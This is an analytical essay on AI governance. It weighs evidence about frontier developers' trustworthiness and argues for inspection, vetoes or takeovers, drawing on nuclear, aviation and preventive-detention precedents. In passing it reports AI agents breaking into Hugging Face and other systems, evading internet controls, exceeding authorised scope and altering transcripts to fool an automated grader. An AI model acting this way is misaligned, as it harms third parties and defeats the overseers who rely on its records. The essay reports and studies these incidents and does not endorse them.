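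Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, but not fake. The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* gives a fuller account, in which he said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt compelled to race because someone less careful might otherwise win. If he is right, OpenAI's problem is a lack of understanding and Anthropic's is more the pressure of competition, so the two would need different remedies.

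Two things make Coxon's testimony more credible. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent AI. NDTV also reported that Coxon left before his shares in the company vested, which suggests that resigning cost him money.

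However, Coxon described a general attitude and did not allege any specific act that an investigator could check. He had also been at Anthropic for only months, having joined that year, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Neither people who resign in protest nor those who stay and own shares are a representative sample of staff. His statement is a good reason to investigate but would not by itself support a finding of untrustworthiness.

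Hubinger's reply also counts somewhat in Anthropic's favor, since he evidently felt able to speak against his employer's interests in public. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids staff to criticize the company. Silence from Meta's employees is therefore weak evidence that they have no complaints. Sharma and Monalisa, writing in the Indian Express, object to relying on employees at all, arguing that the public should not have to wait for a resignation to learn that something is wrong.

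### Who can stop a release

The good intentions of a company's leaders are worth more if someone else can block their decisions when those intentions fail. The reviewers for the safety index looked for people or bodies with this power and found few. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it. It was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Meta's published safety framework had no mechanism for audits. xAI had no procedure linking the discovery of a dangerous ability to a decision about release, and the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

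A missing safeguard is stronger evidence about a developer's trustworthiness than one that exists on paper. If only the chief executive can stop a release, outsiders are relying on one person's judgment. Even when a board can stop it, outsiders cannot be sure that the board would do so or that its decision would last. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, they had full legal authority but too little support to make the decision last. They took him back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

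### Costly restraint

Actions that cost a company money are harder to fake than policies. If an untrustworthy developer would never give up a profitable release for safety, giving one up is strong evidence of good faith. Developers took several actions in 2026 that might count as such evidence. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until later that month. In September it paused more training after an agent got past its internet controls. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training and testing for several weeks and later delayed the pretraining of its next model, although it had already dropped its pledge to pause.

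Other developers showed some restraint too. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. The same doubt applies to the pauses of 2026. They mostly followed embarrassing incidents, while politicians were calling for new laws and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. A selfish company might also have paused then, to avoid lawsuits or a ban. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so withholding it may have been less of a sacrifice than it seemed.

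The most convincing restraint would be a long, expensive delay that nobody had demanded and that outsiders were present to confirm. Anthropic's six-week delay comes fairly close because the company was not ordered to delay, but six weeks is a small part of the time needed to develop a frontier model. The delay is better evidence that Anthropic will accept a modest sacrifice than that it would give up its competitive position.

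### The AI Safety Index

The safety index combines most of these kinds of evidence into grades. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results on a scale where an A is worth 4.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
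|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" means a company's preparations for keeping very advanced AI under human control. All nine companies did badly at this, which supports a rule for the whole industry more than action against any one company.

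The index has attracted several criticisms. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, a French developer, complained that the method penalizes companies that publish their weights and leave safety controls to their customers. All three companies with an F had also ignored the survey, so their grades may partly reflect their unwillingness to answer questions, which is relevant to trust but does not show that their models are dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

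The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether the panel largely agreed or whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade. By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, using a fixed method and giving a written reason for every score. A company could contest such a rating point by point, as it would want to do before an authority acted on the rating. These ratings are narrower, however, because they cover what companies have written and leave out much of what they do.

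The experts considered evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's disclosures or the pauses that followed. Future editions may have less evidence to draw on. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before.

### How often a finding would be wrong

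Even a good test of trustworthiness makes mistakes, and the share of its flags that are wrong depends on how common untrustworthy developers are. If 200 of 1,000 developers are untrustworthy, a test that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others will flag 160 untrustworthy developers and 80 trustworthy ones, so a third of its flags are wrong.

Now suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 developers, or 5 percent, are untrustworthy. The same test flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 trustworthy developers. Only about 30 percent of the flagged developers are untrustworthy, although the test is as accurate as before. An authority that restricted every flagged developer would restrict more than twice as many trustworthy developers as untrustworthy ones.

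These figures help show what standard of proof a measure needs. A two-thirds probability would meet the usual standard in American civil courts, that a claim is more likely true than not, but it falls far short of the standard for a criminal conviction. A probability of 30 percent meets neither standard, but it may still justify an inspection, which places little burden on an innocent company and produces better evidence.

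A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. In the 5 percent case, two independent tests of the same accuracy would both flag 32 untrustworthy developers and fewer than 10 trustworthy ones, which raises the untrustworthy share of flagged developers to about 77 percent. But the commitments study and the safety index would not be independent tests, because both draw heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would do badly in both.

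Nobody knows the base rate of untrustworthiness among frontier developers, since there are only about a dozen of them and no agreed list of the untrustworthy ones. If competition makes nearly all of them unreliable, the rate is far above 20 percent and flagging one would seldom be a mistake, but there would also be little point in singling any out.

### The Three Mile Island inquiry

American nuclear regulators have already had to decide whether a company's management was honest enough to run a dangerous machine. In March 1979, Unit 2 of the two-reactor Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Unit 1 was undamaged, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to stay shut while a board held hearings on whether the operator was fit to run it.

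The evidence became more damaging as the inquiry went on. Investigators found in 1981 that operators had cheated in their licensing examinations. Harold Hartman, a former control room operator, said that staff at Unit 2 had falsified leak measurements before the accident. Prosecutors took up his account, and in 1984 the plant's former operating company, Metropolitan Edison, pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and did not contest six others. Hartman's testimony carried more weight than Coxon's could because it concerned specific records investigators could examine.

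The company had to give reasonable assurance that it would run the reactor safely, and the commission did not have to prove that the company would cause another accident. The company's owner set up a separate company, GPU Nuclear, to operate the plant, changed the management and retrained the operators. The commission voted four to one in May 1985 to allow a restart, and Unit 1 ran again that October, more than six years after the accident.

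The owner could thus recover its permission by replacing people and procedures, without having to show that the old management had been honest. But a six-year inquiry into an AI developer would be useless unless it also restricted the developer in the meantime, because the models under investigation would be obsolete long before it ended. If the developer had to stop work for those six years, it would probably go out of business whatever the inquiry found.

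### Boeing's certification powers

Freedman and Hadfield cite Boeing as a company that does not decide on its own whether its planes are ready to fly. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of this work to Boeing employees, who could, for example, issue the certificates confirming that an individual new aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly (airworthiness certificates).

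In 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the FAA took back Boeing's power to certify new aircraft of that type. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX's flight control software. The FAA did not need proof of deception to act. The power to certify belongs to the FAA, so American law allows it to withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason its head considers appropriate. Boeing continued to design, build and sell aircraft, so the FAA restricted the company mainly in the area where it had lost trust.

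In September 2025, the FAA returned to Boeing part of its power to issue airworthiness certificates. Boeing and the agency would issue them in alternate weeks, so inspectors could compare the aircraft Boeing had approved with those they had checked themselves. A regulator could treat a distrusted AI developer similarly. Outside examiners would first assess the safety of its models instead of the developer, and later the developer would assess every other model itself.

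An AI developer would take much longer than Boeing to prove itself by this method, because Boeing builds hundreds of aircraft a year while a developer releases only a few frontier models. If 300 aircraft in a row pass without a fault, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1 percent. After ten faultless model releases, which might take several years, the regulator could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent. A regulator would also have to gather evidence between releases, for example by checking the developer's tests of unfinished models and how quickly it reports small incidents.

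## Arguments for and against overriding an untrustworthy developer

Proof that a company is untrustworthy does not by itself give anyone the right to make its decisions. Most people distrust some of the companies they deal with, and they respond by buying elsewhere, complaining or suing. The main argument for going further with an AI developer has five premises:

1. Frontier AI development puts people who have not agreed to it at grave risk.
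2. Nobody may impose such a risk without giving adequate assurance of handling it well.
3. An untrustworthy developer cannot give that assurance.
4. Milder measures, such as liability or disclosure, would not supply it.
5. The controlling authority has the standing to act and would do better.

If all five premises are true, the authority may override the developer, but premise 4 limits how far it may go. A power to inspect is justified only if liability and disclosure would fail. A veto over releases or training runs is justified only if inspection would fail too, and a takeover only if even a veto would fail. Premise 5 depends on who the authority is, so defenders of override have to prove it separately for each proposed authority.

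### How large the risk is

Experts disagree widely about premise 1. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the risks of AI. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence with current methods, told the Washington State public affairs broadcaster TVW that the researchers' median view was something like a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone. But in the published results of the 2023 survey, the median was 5 percent for two wordings of the question and 10 percent for a third, and the questions covered permanent loss of human power as well as extinction.

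Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown. TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect people to remain in control of it without drastic measures. They argue that interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. These sceptics therefore think that overriding a developer could cause more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent.

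A defender of premise 1 can reply that acting does not require agreement on the probability of disaster. Suppose an override prevents a loss *L* if the pessimists are right and causes a harm *C* if the sceptics are right, and let *p* be the probability that the pessimists are right. The override is worthwhile if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is a hundred times as large as the harm, a *p* of 1 percent is enough. If centralized control would be as bad as the disaster it prevents, *p* must exceed 50 percent. The two sides could therefore agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about override because they disagree about how harmful it is.

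This reasoning can be abused. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, the public policy writer Aditya Sinha compares it to Pascal's wager. He writes that a large enough harm justifies any pause, and that the party that wants the pause is the one asserting how large the harm is.

The events of 2026 support a more modest version of the premise. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they endangered people outside the test who had not agreed to it. This is good evidence of serious but recoverable harm to outsiders, though not of a coming catastrophe. That evidence is enough to justify inspection, which also serves Narayanan and Kapoor's own goal of reducing uncertainty about AI. A long-term veto would do much more harm than inspection if the sceptics are right, so its defenders also need to show that a catastrophe is reasonably likely.

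### What assurance the public may demand

Taken literally, premise 2 seems to forbid driving, since drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher distinguished mutual risks from one-sided ones. Drivers impose roughly equal risks on one another, but a pilot imposes a risk on the people below that they do not impose on the pilot. Fletcher argued that people harmed by one-sided risks have a right to compensation. A frontier developer resembles the pilot, because a few thousand employees create a risk that billions of people may bear. Even drivers need a license and working brakes, and the comparison supports a stricter standard for developers.

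However, the people at risk may also benefit, and no useful technology is perfectly safe. Amodei argues that developers cannot reduce AI's risks to zero but can make them very small through the right choices. It is hard to decide how small the risks must be. Suppose a dozen developers each release three frontier models a year for ten years, and each model has an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of the 360 models causes a disaster is about 30 percent. A risk that seems tiny to each company can be intolerable to the public, and this is a reason for the public to set the standard.

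Sinha cites a stricter principle from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that when the stakes are irreversible, the worse forecast should take precedence. This principle would also forbid override if applied without limit, because a government with total control of AI might do irreversible damage too. Premise 2 is more plausible if the assurance a developer must give depends on how severe, likely and permanent the harm would be.

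### Whether assurance requires trust

An engineer can test whether a bridge is sound even if a dishonest firm built it. If outsiders could test AI models equally well, premise 3 would be false, because the developer's character would no longer matter.

Examiners now rely heavily on the developer to tell them how it trained the model, which tests it ran and whether the records are complete. A determined company can therefore game its risk reports, as thezvi warned. Models can also make the records unreliable. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, OpenAI's agents tried to trick an automated grader in July by altering the transcripts of their actions. An examiner who reads such transcripts has to trust that the developer protected them from tampering.

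Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are more pessimistic. According to Common Dreams, they believe that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's potential future dangers. If they are right, even an honest developer cannot adequately assure others that its model is safe, which supports a general rule against dangerous models rather than a targeted control.

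Premise 3 matters most when good tests exist but depend on the tester's honesty. In that case, an authority should begin with inspection, so that it can rely on an outsider's observations instead of the developer's word. It has grounds for a veto if the developer obstructs the inspectors or the inspectors find something bad.

### Whether milder measures are enough

Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes through carelessness. According to The New Indian Express, the investor David Sacks argues that liability already puts a price on AI systems that act against people's intentions. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company expects to pay only $10 billion of it. The company would save money by not spending $50 billion on a precaution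 that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent four times that much in expected damage. Liability also comes too late when the harm is irreversible. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation, because he thinks neither is enough alone.

Insurance could help, because an insurer that has to pay for break-ins has a reason to inspect the developer's security and charge careless companies more. This may work for incidents that happen often enough for insurers to estimate their frequency. Sinha argues that nobody can insure against an AI catastrophe, because the 15 percent probability of catastrophe used in one model of the AI race is only the median answer in a survey. If the law required such insurance, companies that could not find an insurer would have to stop. Insurers would then have a veto, so compulsory insurance would hardly be milder than overriding the developer.

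Disclosure takes little effort and gives everyone else better information. Even thezvi finds that Anthropic and OpenAI often disclose alarming or embarrassing facts in their reports. But information helps only if somebody can act on it. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, argue that weak rules can be as harmful as none because they make the industry's existing behavior look legitimate. Their example is a Washington State facial recognition law that Microsoft supported. Many campaigners wanted to ban the police from using the technology, but the law provided for optional audits and consultation instead.

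Competition might also discipline developers. Amodei says that when new recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. In a 2018 talk, the governance researcher Jade Leung gave an older example from biotechnology, where companies that make DNA to order began screening for dangerous orders before the US government adopted the practice as policy. She argued that companies understood AI better than governments did and should lead in governing it, though she did not think they could do so alone.

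Customers can punish a company only for faults that affect them or that they care about. OpenAI's agents attacked third parties, so the company's customers had little reason of their own to leave. Leung herself said that some companies care little about safety and ethics and get away with it. A developer that competes on safety still competes on capability, and thezvi thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals to do both.

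Together these four measures might be adequate against harms that a developer can pay for and others can repair. They offer little protection against an irreversible disaster caused by a developer that misleads its examiners. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for inspection and for a veto over the most dangerous models. A takeover is much harder to justify, because its defenders would have to show that the developer would defy a veto, or that it could not keep a forbidden model from escaping or being stolen.

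### Forfeiture

Another argument for overriding a developer relies on its past conduct. Governments let AI companies largely regulate themselves while those companies promised to test their models, protect the weights and pause if necessary. On this view, a company that breaks these promises loses the freedom it received because of them.

Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, explains how people can forfeit a right to be left alone. She compares a gunman who announces that he is going to kill someone with a man whom an enemy pushes down a well onto the person at the bottom. The gunman has no valid complaint about being stopped, even if his bullet might have missed, because he chose to be a threat. The falling man forfeits nothing because he has done nothing. If the person below may still use force against him, that is because asking that person to die for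 his sake would be unfair.

By Ferzan's standard, a person is also culpable if he is willing to impose an unjustifiable risk and has acted on that willingness. A developer that knowingly skips promised safety tests and then releases its model could meet both conditions. An honest developer with incompetent engineers is closer to the falling man, although it did choose to build the model. An authority may have to stop both developers, but the incompetent one has a better claim to compensation and help.

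One objection to the forfeiture argument is that there was no bargain. Companies were free to train models because no law forbade it, not because a government had given them permission in return for promises. This is largely true of companies in general, but the forfeiture argument is stronger against a developer that used its promises to persuade lawmakers that binding rules were unnecessary, since it gained from others' reliance on its word.

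A successful forfeiture argument removes the company's complaint against being overridden, but it does not show that an override would do any good, and customers and most employees have forfeited nothing. The company also loses only the freedom that depended on its promise. If it promised to test its models honestly, it should lose the right to certify them itself. That supports inspection and a veto over release, but it does not follow that the government may seize the company. Ferzan adds that the state should review its supervision of a person at set times and end it once the person no longer has the culpable attitude. The state should likewise review its override of a company and end it once the company has changed.

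### The race

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, argued in a 2024 essay for *The Economist* that a company's self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. They drew on their experience at OpenAI, where a nonprofit board controlled the company and owed its duty to a public mission. If self-governance failed even there, it is unlikely to work better at ordinary companies.

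Toner and McCauley were parties to the dispute they described, and two later OpenAI directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied that a law firm's review had rejected the idea that AI safety concerns made Altman's dismissal necessary. The failure of one board is also limited evidence. But OpenAI has since described similar pressure itself. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

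A binding rule would let developers that want a joint slowdown have one. OpenAI presents shared standards as a way to keep cautious companies from falling behind, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits on capability until they can better understand and monitor their models (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He did not specify where the first limit should be. A voluntary agreement leaves each company with a reason to cheat, particularly if it thinks others are cheating.

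Sacks objects that OpenAI and Anthropic need nobody's permission to slow down, but a third company could overtake both if they did so voluntarily. President Trump objects instead that the United States must keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins", as Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* quotes him. An American rule can end the race among domestic developers but not the race with foreign ones, and how much it would set the United States back depends on how far ahead American developers are.

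The race argument does not depend on any company acting in bad faith, so it does not justify controlling a particular company. It supports a general rule, with inspectors to detect cheating and a veto over any developer that has reached the limit too early. Rivals would keep racing if the government took over only one company. Taking over all of them would stop the domestic race, but a veto over all of them could do so with far fewer drawbacks.

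### Admission

On November 30, 2026, Amodei and Altman both published proposals for limits on AI that would apply to their own companies. Amodei also wrote, in a passage thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Supporters of override can argue that the public should not trust developers more than their own chief executives do.

An admission is most credible when it harms the speaker, and critics doubt that these admissions do. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's rules would benefit Anthropic because new companies could not afford to comply. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, which made a reputation for responsibility especially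 valuable.

When a company asks for limits, the details of those limits are better evidence of its sincerity than its tone is. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or purely selfish, and that a sincere company would ask for limits 90 percent of the time. If the limits would also hurt its smaller rivals, a selfish company might ask for them 60 percent of the time, so the request should raise the observer's confidence in the company's sincerity only from 50 to 60 percent. If the limits would mainly hurt the company itself, a selfish company might ask for them only 10 percent of the time, and the observer's confidence should rise to 90 percent.

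A company's lobbying is better evidence. In a post on X that Common Dreams reproduces, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill. The bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

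OpenAI's record also shows that a developer's position can change. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wrote that the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight. By 2025, according to Brennan and colleagues, it was proposing that any federal requirements for AI companies be entirely voluntary. In November 2026, the company again asked for limits.

The theory that Anthropic wants to control its regulator also has problems. Sinha points out that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March, and that companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. A selfish motive would not make the danger any less real, just as a contaminated well is no less contaminated because a rival brewer wants the government to close it for the sake of his profits.

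An admission therefore does more to weaken a developer's complaint against the kind of control it requested than to prove anything about the risk. But Amodei's request commits him only to what he asked for. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and Altman has said that by "pacing" he does not mean stopping. Their admissions also cannot commit Meta or xAI. The argument supports inspection of, and a limited veto over, the companies that asked for them, but not a takeover.

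### Property, contract and expression

Opponents of override often begin with property rights. The developer paid to build its model, and its investors expected to be able to profit from selling it. But property rights do not include a right to endanger other people's property. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's power to make landowners cut down red cedars carrying a disease that could ruin nearby apple orchards. The owners had done nothing wrong, and the state did not have to pay them for the value of the trees.

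The danger from an AI model is seldom as well understood as a tree disease, so the precedent is most useful for blocking a model with a demonstrated fault and less useful for forbidding one that does not exist yet. It also offers little support for a government takeover of a developer. A government that seizes a company to run it takes private property for public use, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires it to pay just compensation. If the developer were worth a trillion dollars, the compensation could make a takeover impractical even if it were justified.

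Overriding a developer can also disrupt its contracts with customers who are not at fault. A hospital that has built its records system on a model loses the service if an authority suddenly blocks the model. Where the danger allows, the authority should give such customers time to find a replacement. The risk of disruption is also a reason to prefer a veto before release, when nobody depends on the model yet.

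American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a license before publishing the source code of an encryption program, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

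The same distinction is useful for AI. A ban on publishing a paper about training methods restricts the exchange of ideas and would hinder researchers seeking safer methods. An order not to run a model restricts what a machine does. The free-expression objection is therefore strong against a veto over research papers but weak against a veto over the use of a finished model. Inspection raises the objection only if inspectors begin to penalize researchers for their opinions. Model weights are harder to classify, because they can be published like a text but consist of billions of numbers that no one reads for their meaning.

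### Lost benefits

An override can do harm by delaying things people need. Amodei entered the field because he thought AI would speed up the search for treatments for major diseases, and OpenAI claims that AI is already helping to find treatments and defend against cyberattacks. Suppose a delayed model would have led to a medicine that saves a million lives a year. If the delay lasted six months, 500,000 people would die whom the medicine would have saved, and they would never know that the regulator's decision had affected them.

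Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, such a delay would still break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by just over 0.006 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, so the calculation cannot settle whether to delay. It does show that a delay is justified only if it makes the model safer. If the developer learns nothing in those six months and then releases the same model, patients will have gone without the medicine for no benefit.

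Restricting one developer usually sacrifices fewer benefits than a general rule because other developers can supply similar models. But those models probably pose similar dangers, so the restriction also achieves less. The exception is a company whose models are dangerous because of its own carelessness. An override based on untrustworthiness makes most sense in this case, because customers can switch to a safer developer and the public loses very little.

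Restrictions may also lead to a harmful concentration of power. OpenAI argues that competition among developers helps to prevent this. A takeover would give a government control of privately held technology. The objection from lost benefits is strongest against a takeover or an indefinite ban. Inspection does not take a useful model away from anyone, though it may delay one slightly.

### Restricting a company for what it might do

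The most basic objection to overriding a developer is that it restricts a company for something it has not done. People make the same objection to detaining someone because the state thinks they are dangerous. According to Allen's *Deadly dilemmas III*, critics of preventive detention appeal to the traditional doctrine that a state may generally lock someone up only when there is probable cause to believe that person has harmed others or come very close to it.

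Actual law is less strict than this doctrine. *Preventive Detention in American Theory and Practice* (Klein and Wittes, 2011) calls the belief that preventive detention is contrary to American law and values an article of faith. American courts may hold dangerous defendants before trial and commit people who are both mentally ill and dangerous. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when prevention is justified.

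In *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981), a report for the British penal reform group the Howard League, Jean Floud and Warren Young argued that people have a right to be presumed free of harmful intentions, much as a defendant has a right to be presumed innocent. This presumption of harmlessness means that the public must normally bear the risk that someone will turn out to be dangerous. According to Bottoms and Brownsword's *Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report* (1982), the state may shift that risk onto an offender under four conditions: he threatens grave harm, he is at fault, he has caused or risked grave harm before, and there is no less restrictive way of dealing with him.

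A developer that had carelessly let its agents attack other companies might meet the first three conditions. The last condition corresponds to premise 4 of the main argument. A new developer with no record would not meet the third condition, even if it were reckless. That condition is a reasonable protection in cases of ordinary crime, but in the case of an irreversible catastrophe it might mean that the authority could act only after the event it wanted to prevent, unless a previous near miss counted as having risked grave harm.

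Bottoms and Brownsword object that the fault condition would wrongly rule out quarantine for people with a dangerous infection, who may be blameless. They prefer a test based on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of rights, in which only a competing right can override an individual's right. They argue that the prisoner's claim outweighs the public's because the prisoner's loss of freedom is certain, while the harm to the public is only possible. They also criticize the Floud report for suggesting that public fear turns a risk into a danger, because irrational fear could then justify mass detention. An authority should be equally careful with opinion polls that show people are afraid of AI.

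The report distinguished between people who would not have offended again and people whom the authorities had wrongly judged to be dangerous. It held that detaining someone could be justified if the judgment was sound, even if the person would have done no harm. Similarly, a reckless developer could get lucky with a model that never escapes. Blocking the model would have prevented no harm, but it would not have been unjust to the developer, just as it is not unjust to stop a drunk driver who would have gotten home safely. Bottoms and Brownsword regard the distinction as a weakness in the report. It does create a danger for developers, because if an authority can call every unnecessary override sound, nobody can show that it makes too many mistakes.

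Companies have a much weaker claim to the presumption of harmlessness than people do. Dworkin's test depends on the equal concern and respect that a government owes its citizens. Duff (2013), in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, likewise explains the presumption of innocence by how a state should treat its citizens and how citizens should treat one another. A company cannot be imprisoned and has no private life to lose. Some companies already have to prove that they are harmless before they act. In the United States, for instance, a drug maker must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

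However, a company consists of people, who keep their own rights. A government that dislikes an executive's politics could ruin the company to punish the executive. An order that forbids named researchers to work in AI restricts them as individuals, so they should have the full protection of the presumption. *Preventive Justice*, a description of an Oxford research project by Britain's research funding agency, UKRI, accepts that the state may use coercion to prevent harm, but warns that preventive measures can make otherwise lawful conduct unlawful. A targeted control makes such conduct unlawful for one company but not for its rivals, so the company should at least be told the evidence and have a chance to answer it.

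Duff's account also helps in deciding how much evidence each measure against a developer requires. He argues that there are many presumptions of innocence, which take different amounts of evidence to rebut. An English prosecutor, for example, needs only a realistic prospect of conviction to put someone on trial, while the court needs proof of guilt to convict. Reasonable suspicion of a developer could similarly justify inspecting it without justifying a ban.

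Ferzan argues that wrongly restraining someone is less serious than wrongly convicting them, because "I wasn't going to" is a weaker complaint than "I didn't". She also argues that failing to restrain a dangerous person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, because it allows a harm that the state could have stopped. Both points favor a standard of proof for restraint below proof beyond a reasonable doubt, such as clear and convincing evidence. She still tentatively recommends the criminal standard, because states have far more resources than individuals and tend to overreact to threats.

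Her reasons for caution are weaker when the state is dealing with one of the world's richest companies. Clear and convincing evidence would be a suitable standard for a lasting veto over a named developer's models. In an emergency, an authority could block a model for a few days on weaker evidence if a court promptly reviewed the order. A takeover should require something close to the criminal standard, because the owners lose everything and the government cannot easily give back a company's staff, models and secrets once it has absorbed them.

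## Legal powers and proposals for controlling developers

A government that wants to control AI developers can use general rules, targeted controls or both. A general rule constrains even developers whose faults nobody has discovered, but it burdens careful companies along with careless ones. A targeted control affects only the company it names, but the authority has to prove its case against that company, and an official could misuse the power to punish a political opponent.

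In the United States, Congress has less freedom to target a company than agencies and courts do, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named party without a trial. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a law that barred federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company. The court reasoned that Congress meant to protect government networks, not to punish Kaspersky. Whether a court would uphold a law that named an AI developer would probably depend on the same distinction.

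### Whether to suppose every developer a knave

In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave who pursues only his private interest. He defended it because people behave worse in groups, not because he thought most people were knaves. A man who would be ashamed to cheat for himself loses most of that shame when his party approves. A company is also such a group, so Hume's reasoning supports strict general rules for AI developers even if most of their employees are decent.

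The economist Bruno Frey replied in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that such rules drive out good conduct, because people who do the right thing from conviction lose some of that conviction when the law treats them as cheats. His evidence included a comparison of Swiss cantons, in which people evaded less tax where citizens had more say through direct votes. The cantons differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

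Frey's objection applies more to a developer's staff than to its shareholders, who mostly want a return on their money. A safety researcher who has to fill in a long official checklist may stop looking for dangers that are not on it. A law that treats every disclosure as an admission of guilt would also discourage voluntary searches like the one that led Anthropic to discover three break-ins by its models.

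The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine trust with strictness in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts with persuasion. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, criminal charges, suspension of the company's license, and finally revocation. It moves back down when the company begins to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the steps as a pyramid because a regulator should settle most cases at the wide base and very few at the top.

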